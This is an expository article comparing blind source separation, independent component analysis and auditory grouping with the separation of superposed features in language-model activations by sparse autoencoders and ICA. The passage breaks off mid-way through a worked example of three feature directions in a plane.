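# Blind source separation and auditory grouping cues as guides to separating superposed features in neural networks

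## What do mixed sounds and neural network activations have in common?

Blind source separation is a branch of signal processing that recovers original signals from recordings of their sum, with little or no prior knowledge of the signals or how they were mixed. Auditory scene analysis, a term from the psychologist Albert Bregman, is the way hearing sorts a mixture of sounds by source. People who study the inside of neural networks have a similar problem. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Much current work assumes that this vector is also a sum, to which each feature (a property of the input that the network represents) adds its own direction. Under that assumption, finding out what the network represents requires separating the sum into the contributions of individual features.

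### The cocktail party problem

Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, asked how people recognise what one person is saying while others are talking, which he called the "cocktail party problem", and on what logical basis one could design a machine to do it. He suggested that listeners might use the voices' different directions, the speakers' lips and gestures, differences in pitch, pace and accent, and the likelihood of some words following others. He removed every cue except the last by putting two messages from the same speaker on one tape. Listeners had to repeat one message aloud, and could replay the tape as often as they liked. They found this very hard, and played some phrases 10 to 20 times, but they separated the messages almost entirely. The difficulty vanished when listeners heard one message in each ear.

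Cherry was mostly interested in attention, in how a listener selects one voice. In *The cocktail party problem*, McDermott traces research on how listeners separate the voices in the first place to Bregman, who began about two decades after Cherry. Engineers worked on how a machine could separate them. Their best-known method is independent component analysis (ICA), which unmixes signals by finding directions whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) write in *Independent Component Analysis* that ICA began with problems closely related to the cocktail party problem.

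### One equation for both

Hyvärinen and Oja start from a room with two speakers and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two speakers' speech signals at one moment, and x₁ and x₂ are the two microphones' readings at the same moment. Each weight depends on the distance between a speaker and a microphone (a₁₂ is the weight of voice 2 in microphone 1) and stays constant over time. In matrix form, the model is x = As. It leaves out time delays, and therefore the echoes in a real room. If A were known, s could be found by ordinary algebra. "Blind" means that A is unknown, so both A and s must be estimated from x.

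Written column by column, the sum is x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …, where the column aᵢ lists how strongly source i reaches each microphone. The same form applies to networks, where x is the activation for one token, with one entry per dimension. The number sᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present on that token, and is usually zero. The column aᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the activation.

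The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) models network features with the same equation, written in different letters. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) had already made the link to source separation, listing the "sources" of ICA and the "features" of interpretability research among several names for the same hidden variables. Pairing microphones with dimensions, and moments with tokens, is an inference from the shared form of the equation.

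Sound pressures add because of physics. In *Auditory Scene Analysis*, Bregman (2008) says that each ear receives the "moment-by-moment arithmetic sum" of the pressures from the separate events. The idea that features add in trained networks, however, is a hypothesis that needs evidence, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Klindt and colleagues ran a small test of it. They gave a vision model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, and found that the activations for the elephant and the ball added up to roughly the activation for the combined picture. They found the same with photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

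The pixel result makes sense, since opaque objects hide one another where sounds add, a contrast that McDermott draws. So a picture is a poor model of a sound mixture, but a network's activation for the picture may be a decent one. Ten examples from vision are still thin support for a claim about language models, and there are awkward cases. Shi and colleagues cite work in which days, months and years lie on circles in two-dimensional planes of activation space, which a single direction with a single strength cannot express. (Several correlated features, each with its own direction, could also produce a circle, so the reading of these cases is in dispute.)

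### Superposition

The room above has as many microphones as voices, but a network probably has fewer dimensions than features. A space of m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model might usefully track far more than m properties of text. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

A neuron that responds to unrelated things can be a sign of superposition, but it isn't proof. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions and both are rotated by 45 degrees against the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features, but the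 directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues use this example to distinguish superposition from mere mixing within neurons. The rotated case corresponds to the room with two voices and two microphones, and superposition corresponds to the room with too few microphones.

A nonlinear readout can separate overlapping features with little error when the features are rare. The smallest case in the survey has two features in one dimension. Each has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise zero, independently of the other. The network gives one feature the direction +1 and the other −1, so the activation is x = s₁ − s₂. A readout that takes positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 is wrong only when both are present, because they then cancel to zero. With p = 0.01, that happens on one token in ten thousand, and this readout accounts for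 about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for only half, however rare the features are. The method that researchers mostly use on real networks also relies on rare features and a nonlinear readout.

### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained network nobody knows the directions beforehand, so researchers estimate them from a large collection of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large learned set. The set is the dictionary, and each direction in it is an atom. A latent is the number that says how strongly its atom is present. The version of Bricken and colleagues comes down to three lines:

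z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation x, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a bias c and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to give the latents z. The decoder multiplies z by D, whose columns are the atoms, and adds b back to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower the loss. The squared term in the loss grows as the reconstruction gets worse, the penalty grows with the total size of the latents, and λ sets the balance between them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the penalty as a limited budget, under which a latent stays large only if it improves the reconstruction enough. Most latents are zero on any one token, and L0 is the number of nonzero latents.

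Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They deliberately kept the encoder simple because a stronger, iterative method might recover features that the network itself, limited to simple operations, could not use. The worry is plausible, but Shi and colleagues report that later researchers repeated it and left open whether it holds empirically. The penalty also encourages the autoencoder to shrink latents even when they are rightly active. Some later designs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents.

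D is an estimate of A in the mixture equation, and z is an estimate of s. These estimates may be wrong, so Shi and colleagues call the entries of z "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the network actually represents.

### Order, sign and scale

Even a perfect separation leaves the size, sign and order of the sources unknown. A source with the column (2, 2) and the value 0.5 at some moment adds (1, 1) to the mixture, but so would a source with the column (1, 1) and the value 1, or the column (−1, −1) and the value −1. Only the product of column and value reaches the microphones. Hyvärinen and Oja fix the size by convention, giving every source a variance of one, but this does not determine the sign. The numbering of the voices is also arbitrary, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

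These ambiguities are mild next to the one that remains if nobody assumes anything about the sources. For any invertible matrix M,

x = As = (AM⁻¹)(Ms),

so Ms explains the recordings exactly as well as s does, and its entries can be arbitrary blends of the voices. With more features than dimensions the freedom is greater still, because different values of s can produce the same x even when A is known. A separation method needs an assumption that rules the blends out. ICA assumes that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian; an SAE relies on few latents being active at once. If the assumption is true and strong enough, the only alternatives left are those that reorder, flip or rescale the sources. The sources are then identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions fix them apart from these harmless changes.

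SAEs deal with scale and sign by design. Implementations often fix the scale by giving the atoms a standard length, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. ReLU fixes the sign by keeping the latents from going negative, though a property that runs both ways, say from hot to cold, may then take two latents. The order of the latents remains arbitrary, so latent 17 in one trained autoencoder has no particular relation to latent 17 in another, and anyone comparing the two has to match them up first. A convention about scale also doesn't recover the true scale. A researcher learns only the product of atom and latent, which is how much the atom contributes to the activation, much as an engineer can learn how loudly a voice reached the microphones without learning how loudly the person spoke.

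### Unmixing and grouping

Comparisons between hearing and neural networks tend to conflate unmixing, which finds the directions that make up a mixture and their strengths, with grouping, which determines which of those parts belong to the same thing. The difference is hard to see with two voices and two microphones, because each output of ICA is a whole voice and nothing remains to group.

Virtanen (2007), in *Monaural Sound Source Separation by Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, starts with a single-channel recording and splits its spectrogram, a chart of how much of each frequency is present at each moment, into components. Each component has a fixed spectrum and a strength that varies over time. A complex sound usually needs several components, so they have to be sorted by instrument afterwards. Virtanen found that unsupervised sorting methods did not perform well enough, and instead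 used the original recordings as a reference. Casey and Westner (2000), in *Separation of Mixed Audio Sources by Independent Subspace Analysis*, had earlier proposed automating the sorting by measuring how similar every pair of components was and clustering the resulting matrix.

In hearing, separating sounds depends mostly on grouping. *Auditory scene analysis* (Bregman, 1993) describes a process that splits the incoming signal into components, then links those whose relations would be "very improbable" if they came from unrelated events. The ear splits the signal mainly by frequency, which yields fragments of voices. The cues Bregman is known for, such as parts starting at the same moment, are rules for putting these fragments together. They give little guidance on how to find the fragments, whereas blind source separation is mostly a theory of unmixing.

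In one of Cherry's experiments, the listener could recognize the parts of a mixture but could not group them. Cherry strung 150 newspaper clichés together into speeches and mixed two of the speeches, both in the same speaker's voice. The listener could predict a whole cliché from a word or two, but nothing linked one cliché to the next, and he picked out roughly equal numbers from both speeches. Cherry concluded that separation appeared impossible.

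An SAE unmixes activations into a list of active latents for each token, but it does not sort the latents into groups. Sorting might matter in at least two ways. First, a single feature may be spread over several latents, a failure that Shi and colleagues document as feature splitting, and sorting would show which latents belong to the same feature. Second, several features may describe the same object. Klindt and colleagues write the activation for "pink elephant" as the sum of those for "elephant" and "pink". If that held exactly, an elephant beside a pink ball and a pink elephant beside a plain ball would produce the same total, and even perfect unmixing would not reveal which object was pink. This is an inference from their equations. A real network presumably distinguishes the two scenes, perhaps with additional features or by storing the objects at different positions.

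### The correspondence and its first mismatches

| | Mixed sounds | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| x | all microphone readings at one moment | the activation for one token |
| One entry of x | one microphone | one dimension |
| sᵢ | the signal of one voice | the strength of one feature |
| aᵢ | how strongly the voice reaches each microphone | the direction of the feature |
| Unmixing | ICA and related methods | SAE atoms and latents |
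| Grouping | which components make up one voice | which latents make up one feature or describe one object |
| *Mismatch:* order of samples | continuous time | discrete tokens |
| *Mismatch:* ties between sources | speakers are roughly independent | one feature may imply another |
| *Mismatch:* answer key | separate recordings can exist | no one has recorded the features separately |

A musical note changes slowly from one fraction of a second to the next, so Virtanen penalises jumps in a component's strength between neighbouring frames. This penalty improved the detection of pitched sounds, whereas a penalty that encourages sparseness, which SAEs depend on, brought no significant gain. Tokens are discrete, and neighbouring ones can differ completely, so methods that rely on smooth change may not carry over to network activations. Basic ICA is unaffected, because Hyvärinen and Oja drop the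 time index and treat each moment as a separate draw of a random variable. A standard SAE treats tokens in much the same way.

Independence is a reasonable first assumption for the voices of two strangers talking in a room, and Hyvärinen and Oja add that it need not hold exactly. Features can be logically linked in ways that voices are not. For example, a token inside a Python function is always inside computer code. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that in the extreme case, where two features occur together on every input, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

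The lack of known correct answers is perhaps the most awkward of the three. Virtanen built his test mixtures from samples of instruments and drums, so he could compare each separated sound with the original. Researchers can't do that with the features of a trained language model, so they use indirect tests, such as whether a description in words predicts when a latent is active. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions stayed very close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such tests.

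## Can independent component analysis find interpretable features?

ICA searches for directions along which the data have an unusual distribution. Unlike an SAE, it has no reconstruction loss or sparsity penalty, and in its standard form it returns at most one direction, called a component, per dimension. For several years, language model researchers treated ICA as a weak alternative to SAEs. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that it seemed weak largely because of how people had run it.

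### Centring, whitening and rotating

ICA works on a large table of samples, such as the activations for a million tokens. It first subtracts each coordinate's average. It then whitens the data, which means applying a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each one unit variance. Finally, it rotates the whitened data until the outputs are as independent as possible.

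Take the mixture x = As with as many sources as dimensions, and give every source unit variance. Independent sources are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. Whitening chooses a matrix V such that z = Vx has the covariance

(VA)(VA)ᵀ = I.

A matrix VA with this property can only rotate or reflect. Since z = (VA)s, whitening undoes all of the mixing except an unknown rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection.

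Correlations can't determine the rotation. For any rotation R, the covariance of Rz is RIRᵀ = I, so whitened data stays uncorrelated however it is rotated. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A has m² entries, but the covariance matrix of m recordings contains only m(m + 1)/2 distinct numbers. The difference, m(m − 1)/2, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in m dimensions. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has 768-dimensional activations, so correlations would leave 294,528 angles undetermined.

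*Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (Ogawa and Matsumoto, 2026) describes two kinds of information that can close this gap. One is correlation across time, which helps only if the samples come in a meaningful order. The other, which ICA uses, is that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian.

Independent component analysis cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another. Two independent Gaussian sources with unit variance have a joint density proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the samples leaves this distribution unchanged, so no statistic could reveal the original axes. A single Gaussian source can still be recovered, because once the other sources are known, only one perpendicular direction is left for it. Pierre Comon, a French signal-processing researcher, proved in 1994 that if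 the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, any rotation that makes the outputs independent recovers the sources, apart from their order and sign.

### A worked example

Comon's result establishes which rotation is right but doesn't provide a way to find it. Most ICA algorithms rely on the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. A wrong rotation gives outputs that mix several sources, and these mixtures are usually closer to Gaussian than the sources are. The algorithms therefore look for the rotation that makes the outputs least Gaussian.

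One measure of this is excess kurtosis. For an output y with mean zero and unit variance, it is

κ(y) = E[y⁴] − 3,

where E means the average over samples. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a signal that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it.

Suppose that two independent sources are each nonzero 10% of the time, with values of equal size and random sign. For unit variance, the nonzero values must be ±√10, about ±3.16. The average fourth power is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so each source has an excess kurtosis of 7. Now take the output at an angle θ from the first source:

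y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

Expanding y⁴ and averaging gives

κ(y) = 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The fourth-power value is 7 along either source, about 6.1 at 15 degrees away from it, 4.4 at 30 degrees and 3.5 at 45 degrees, where the output is an equal blend. All of these outputs have the same variance and any perpendicular pair is uncorrelated, so only the fourth power distinguishes the right axes.

The contrast grows with the number of sources. An equal blend of n such sources has an excess kurtosis of 7/n, so with 768 sources it would be below 0.01. A random direction through the activations should therefore look almost Gaussian even if every underlying source is very sparse.

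Kurtosis can also miss sources that are far from Gaussian. If a source like those above is nonzero with probability p, its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3. That is 97 for a source active on one token in a hundred, but zero, the same as for a Gaussian, for a source active on one token in three. Hyvärinen and Oja also point out that a few extreme samples can dominate an average of fourth powers.

### The FastICA objective

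FastICA, a widely used algorithm that Hyvärinen introduced in the late 1990s, can replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly. A common choice is G(u) = log cosh u, which behaves like u²/2 near zero and like |u| far from it. The algorithm looks for a rotation W, with outputs y = Wz, that maximises

Σⱼ (E[G(yⱼ)] − E[G(ν)])², subject to WWᵀ = I,

where ν is a Gaussian variable with unit variance. In the example, the average of log cosh is about 0.25 along a true source and 0.30 at 45 degrees, against 0.37 for a Gaussian. The sources are again the directions farthest from Gaussian. (Liu and Han write a shorter version that maximises the average of G itself. For sparse sources its sign has to be reversed, since the average is lowest along a source.)

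FastICA starts from random directions and replaces each direction w with

E[z tanh(wᵀz)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)] w.

It then makes all the directions perpendicular again and repeats the two operations until the directions stop changing. Each step uses averages over the whole data set and requires no learning rate. The objective scores each output separately and does not directly measure whether two outputs depend on each other. The constraint WWᵀ = I keeps the outputs uncorrelated.

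### Word embeddings and a weak baseline

Researchers applied ICA to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from text, before applying it to the inner layers of language models. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied FastICA to 300-dimensional embeddings and found that many axes had a recognisable meaning. The word "ferrari" had large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things, and "kurosawa" had large values on one for film and another for Japanese things.

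To measure this, they took the five words with the highest values on an axis, added an unrelated word, and computed how clearly it stood apart from the others. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and 1.04 for another whitening method. All three methods return whitened data and differ only in the rotation, so ICA's higher score must come from information beyond correlations.

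Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages. After they reordered the axes, the same meanings appeared in each language, such as first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. In a translation test on one set of embeddings, matching ICA axes found the right word 43% of the time, compared with 2% for PCA and 79% for a method that had learned from known translation pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues call ICA comparable to the supervised baselines, which is generous for the original embeddings. The claim holds better after a random linear distortion of each language's embeddings. ICA stayed at 43%, because whitening cancels such distortions, while a supervised method restricted to rotations fell from 78% to 20%.

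In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), Musil and Mareček describe the components as mostly semantic and close to binary. Usually only one side of a component, positive or negative, had a clear meaning. This is encouraging because ICA does not require one-sidedness, whereas an SAE has it by design. They could also find words with two properties by multiplying the corresponding components. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) extended the approach to activations of Llama 3 70B and treated each component as a feature that is either present or absent.

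In the best-known comparison of ICA with SAEs, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Huben and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe what activates each feature, then scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity. Across 150 features per method, SAE latents scored far higher than features from ICA, PCA and random directions. The advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4 the SAE scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer it brought only a minimal improvement.

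The comparison also gave ICA 10 to 50 times fewer examples than the autoencoders. In a comment on the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of the researchers explained that they had found no working version of ICA for graphics processors, so they used a standard implementation on about a million examples. The researcher doubted that more data would help much, because ICA can't return more components than dimensions and so has no room for rare features.

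### Making ICA fit language models

Liu and Han tried independent component analysis partly because SAEs require so much computation and storage. They report that Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and required saving about 20 pebibytes of activations. They wanted a first look that would take little computation and might show where training SAEs is worthwhile.

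They fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer from the residual stream, the vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. They also fitted ICA separately to the models' token embeddings. Plain FastICA often failed to converge on activations, so they made three changes.

- They divided each activation by its length before centring and whitening, so that a few tokens with enormous activations couldn't dominate the fit.
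- They relaxed the stopping rule. The standard rule rejects a whole layer if even one component is still turning after the permitted number of iterations. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had settled, and flagged the others as unstable.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

The effect of the first two changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small was as follows:

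| One million activations per layer | Strict rule | With the 95% rule as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2 layers accepted, 3,492 iterations | 6 layers accepted, 2,954 iterations |
| Activations divided by their length | 8 layers accepted, 3,107 iterations | 10 layers accepted, 2,741 iterations |

Liu and Han summarise this as a 400% increase in accepted layers. Some of that increase comes from a lower standard, but under the strict rule alone, normalisation still raised the number from two to eight. With 100,000 activations per layer, however, seven layers passed the strict rule with or without normalisation.

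Dividing by length also creates a theoretical problem. If x is a sum of independent sources, dividing x by its length rescales every source by a factor that depends on all of them, so the rescaled sources are no longer independent. Comon's theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover this step, which Liu and Han defend by its results.

### Kurtosis and context length

In all three models, random directions had an excess kurtosis near zero, as the worked example predicts. Directions from publicly released SAEs had clearly higher values, and ICA components had the highest. The ICA result only confirms that the optimisation worked. The SAE result is more informative because the SAEs were not trained to have high kurtosis.

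The comparison between ICA and SAEs is probably biased towards ICA, though. Each component has a reading direction, whose dot product with the activation gives the component's strength, and a writing direction, which is what the component contributes to the activation. Liu and Han measured kurtosis along reading directions for ICA but along writing directions, the atoms, for the SAE. When atoms overlap, a projection onto one atom also picks up parts of others, and this mixing makes the distribution more Gaussian. The SAE's latents might therefore have much heavier tails than the projections onto its atoms.

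High kurtosis gives little information about what a component responds to, so Liu and Han also measured how much text each component needs. They took the tokens on which a component was strongest and gave the model only the last one to eleven tokens of the passage. The context length was the length of the shortest excerpt that kept the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. They call the average context length over roughly 20 examples the component's effective receptive field.

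Early layers consisted mainly of components that needed only the current token. Components that needed the longest context were often most common in the middle layers. Kurtosis and context length were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.41 and −0.50. A GPT-2 component for the word "after", for example, had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed one token of context. Another, for the repetition of an earlier section header, had an excess kurtosis of 23 and needed nearly eight tokens. Exceptions included a Qwen component for a memorised string of code, which had a kurtosis of 184 but needed more context than the test allowed.

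Kurtosis may mostly track how rarely a source is active, which affects how much weight to put on it as a sign of interpretability. By the formula 1/p − 3, where p is the fraction of tokens on which a source is active, a kurtosis of 298 corresponds to activity on about one token in 300. Liu and Han suggest that high-kurtosis components are easier to label because they respond to short, recurring patterns that are visible in the top examples. A feature that follows the topic of a whole document may be just as real, but it will be harder to pick out, both by kurtosis and by a human reader.

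### Can people label the components?

Liu and Han had people evaluate 50 randomly chosen components from each model, excluding those that had not converged. An expert looked at the strongest examples of each component, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate it. Of the 150 components, the annotators labelled 127 with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and 8 remained unclear. The most common type was tied to a particular word (54 components), and another 33 components responded to short phrases. Others followed sentence structure, genre or repetition.

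The component for "after" scored −22.4 on a sentence about playing outside after finishing homework and was the strongest component on that word. Replacing "after" with "when" shrank the component's score to −1.0 and moved it from first to 18th place. A less literal component was active on advice about video games but not on sentences of the same form about dinner guests or office managers.

A second expert then reviewed the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of test sentences. The expert supported 121, partially supported six and rejected none; 112 labels scored at least 8 out of 10. The revisions mostly made labels narrower. For example, "Scientific research, citation" became the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

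These figures are good evidence that ICA components are rarely meaningless, but weaker evidence about how ICA compares with SAEs, because the audit covered only ICA components. The second expert saw the first one's labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had worked separately.

Liu and Han also followed single words through the layers. They wrote a short paragraph with four uses of "bank", two financial and two about a river. At the embedding layer all four had identical components, since the embedding depends only on the word. In later layers, the first river "bank" gained components for water, places and sitting from the grassy scene just before it. The second river "bank" had components for finance, because the words that identify it as a river bank come after it and the model had only processed the phrase about a bank with counters and accounts.

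### ICA against SAEs on the same tests

Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. In one, sparse probing, a researcher picks the few features that best distinguish, for example, world news from other news, and trains a simple classifier on only those features. If the classifier does well, the method has concentrated the relevant information in a few features. ICA scores can be negative, so Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative half. Over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat a set of SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so having few features doesn't alone explain the result.

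The other test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing features has a specific effect. It sets the features most associated with one class to zero, rebuilds the activation, and measures the change in classifiers for all classes. Ideally, only the classifier for the chosen class gets worse. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it when the test removed more. Liu and Han point out that an SAE has many more features than ICA, so removing the same number from each takes out a much larger share of ICA's features. They also warn against relying on this test alone, since its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

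A direct comparison paired each ICA writing direction with the closest SAE atom, measured by the cosine of the angle between them (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular). Most components had a moderate match. Among the audited GPT-2 components, the lowest, median and highest cosines were 0.10, 0.44 and 0.75. By a rough calculation, the closest of 30,000 randomly placed atoms to a random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the median match is well above chance and the weakest is no better than chance. In the weakest examples, the nearest SAE latent was inactive on the token where the ICA component was strongest, so the two also differed in behaviour.

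Within a sentence, SAE latents tended to peak on one or two tokens, while several ICA components stayed active over a longer stretch. For example, one ICA component for finance was strong on "bank" and again around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Either pattern could be what the network uses, and the comparison can't show which.

### One component per dimension

The most serious limitation of ICA is the number of components. FastICA can find at most 768 per layer in GPT-2 Small, while the public SAE for the same layer has tens of thousands of atoms. On some layers, FastICA converged only with fewer components than dimensions, so those components can't fully reconstruct the activation.

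If the network represents more features than it has dimensions, ICA has too few components for all of them, and its scores, which are linear readouts, can't separate overlapping features cleanly. When two features share one axis, as in the superposition example above, whitening leaves a single number, so ICA has nothing to rotate. A component could then be one strong feature with some interference from others, or a blend of several features that happen to share a theme. A high-confidence label doesn't rule out a blend. For this reason, Liu and Han present ICA as a complement to SAEs and suggest versions of ICA that allow more sources than dimensions as a next step.

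*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, gives two reasons why classical ICA may not suit activations. One is the same limit, and the other is that features may not be independent. The review now also reports that ICA can perform comparably to SAEs, citing Liu and Han.

### Does independence do the work?

Neuroscientists have argued over whether ICA needs independent sources. They use it on functional MRI scans, which measure activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. ICA models the scan as a sum of activity patterns, usually treating each voxel as one sample. There is no physical reason why two patterns should be independent across voxels, yet the method gives useful results.

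Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, attributed ICA's success on fMRI data to sparsity. They simulated two patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 voxels, each with a rectangle of active voxels whose values were higher on average than the background, and moved one rectangle to change the overlap. The patterns are independent if the second rectangle covers the same share of the first rectangle as it does of the whole grid. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid and overlapped by the amount needed for independence, FastICA and Infomax, another popular ICA algorithm, both failed to separate the patterns. When they moved the rectangles apart, which made the patterns dependent, both algorithms succeeded. With smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, both succeeded whatever the overlap.

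In a follow-up experiment, three volunteers watched two flashing checkerboard wedges in a circular field. Each wedge spanned 120 degrees, so an overlap of 40 degrees made them independent within the disc (40/120 = 120/360). ICA recovered the two responses at most marginally better at this overlap than at others. It usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active voxels a smaller share of the total.

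Daubechies and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason. FastICA and Infomax work best for a family of source distributions that includes a heavy-tailed one, proportional to exp(−α|s|). If the sources follow this distribution and the noise is Gaussian, the most probable sources minimise a squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of |s|. The basic SAE loss has the same form. If Daubechies and colleagues are right, ICA and SAEs would find similar directions partly because both respond to sparsity, which would fit the raised kurtosis of SAE atoms.

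Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the simulation had used sources that kurtosis cannot distinguish from Gaussian ones. Mixing a rectangle with its background produces a distribution with two peaks, and for the medium and large rectangles its excess kurtosis is close to zero, the value for a Gaussian. Calhoun and colleagues generated truly independent sources with the same distributions and added a case in which the active region covered nearly everything. The table gives the kurtosis of the two sources and the separation error, where zero is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good. ICA-EBM is a more flexible algorithm that adapts to the shape of the distribution.

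| Active region | Excess kurtosis | FastICA error | Infomax error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

FastICA and Infomax did best on the very large region, which is the least sparse by the definition Daubechies and colleagues used. ICA-EBM separated all four cases. These results convincingly explain the failures and show that ICA as such doesn't need sparse sources.

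The very large region is weaker evidence against sparsity than it looks, because when nearly every voxel is active, the few inactive ones are the exceptions. After centring, the signal is again mostly near zero with occasional large values. Calhoun and colleagues note that sparsity depends on where zero is set. They didn't rerun the checkerboard experiment, but it can't separate the two explanations anyway, since shrinking the active share of the brain would normally raise both sparsity and kurtosis. The dispute doesn't seem to have changed how neuroscientists describe the method. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* still explains ICA as maximising independence and reports that it is widely used on brain scans.

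For network activations, the point on which both sides agree may matter most: ICA can sometimes separate sources that are not independent. The worked example can be extended to see when. Keep two sources that are each active 10% of the time with random signs, but let q be the probability that both are active at once. They remain uncorrelated, so whitening changes nothing, and the excess kurtosis at angle θ becomes

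κ = 7 + (600q − 20) cos²θ sin²θ.

If the sources are independent, the probability q that both are active is 0.01, and the kurtosis is 7 for each source and 3.5 for the equal blend, as before. If they are never active together, q is zero and the blend's kurtosis drops to 2, so the sources stand out more clearly than they would under independence. The rectangles that Daubechies and colleagues moved apart are a similar case. But once q exceeds 1/30, so that each source is active more than a third of the time that the other is, the blend has a higher kurtosis than either source. If the two are always active together, the blend's kurtosis reaches 17, and a search for maximum kurtosis will return the blends instead of the sources.

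## What if there are more features than dimensions?

ICA returns at most one component per dimension because it unmixes by multiplying by a matrix, and no matrix can recover more sources than there are sensors. Suppose m microphones record n voices, with n larger than m, and let A be the m × n matrix that mixes the voices into the recordings. An unmixing matrix W would have to satisfy WA = I, where I is the n × n identity matrix. But A reduces the n voices to m numbers, so WA has rank at most m, while I has rank n, and no such W exists.

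The closest linear substitute is the pseudoinverse of A. It returns the code with the smallest sum of squares among all those that reproduce the recordings exactly. If A has full rank, multiplying the pseudoinverse by A gives a projection whose diagonal entries sum to m. An output therefore contains, on average over the n sources, only m/n of its own source's strength, plus interference from the other sources. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, m/n is about 19%.

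Having fewer sensors than sources also splits separation into two problems. Knowing A is enough to compute s when there are as many microphones as voices, but not when there are fewer. An engineer then has to find the directions (the dictionary) and work out, for every sample, which were active and how strongly (the code).

Sources that are often silent make the first problem easier. *Sparse Component Analysis (SCA) Based on Adaptive Time—Frequency Thresholding* (2023) describes a method that looks for points where only one source is active. The readings at such a point are a multiple of one column of A, so when plotted, these points lie on straight lines through the origin, one per source. Finding the code takes a further assumption.

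### Three directions in a plane

Take three features in two dimensions, with unit directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of them have a dot product of −1/2, and all three add up to zero. Adding the same number t to all three strengths therefore leaves the activation unchanged, and the codes that fit it exactly are

(s₁ + t, s₂ + t, s₃ + t).

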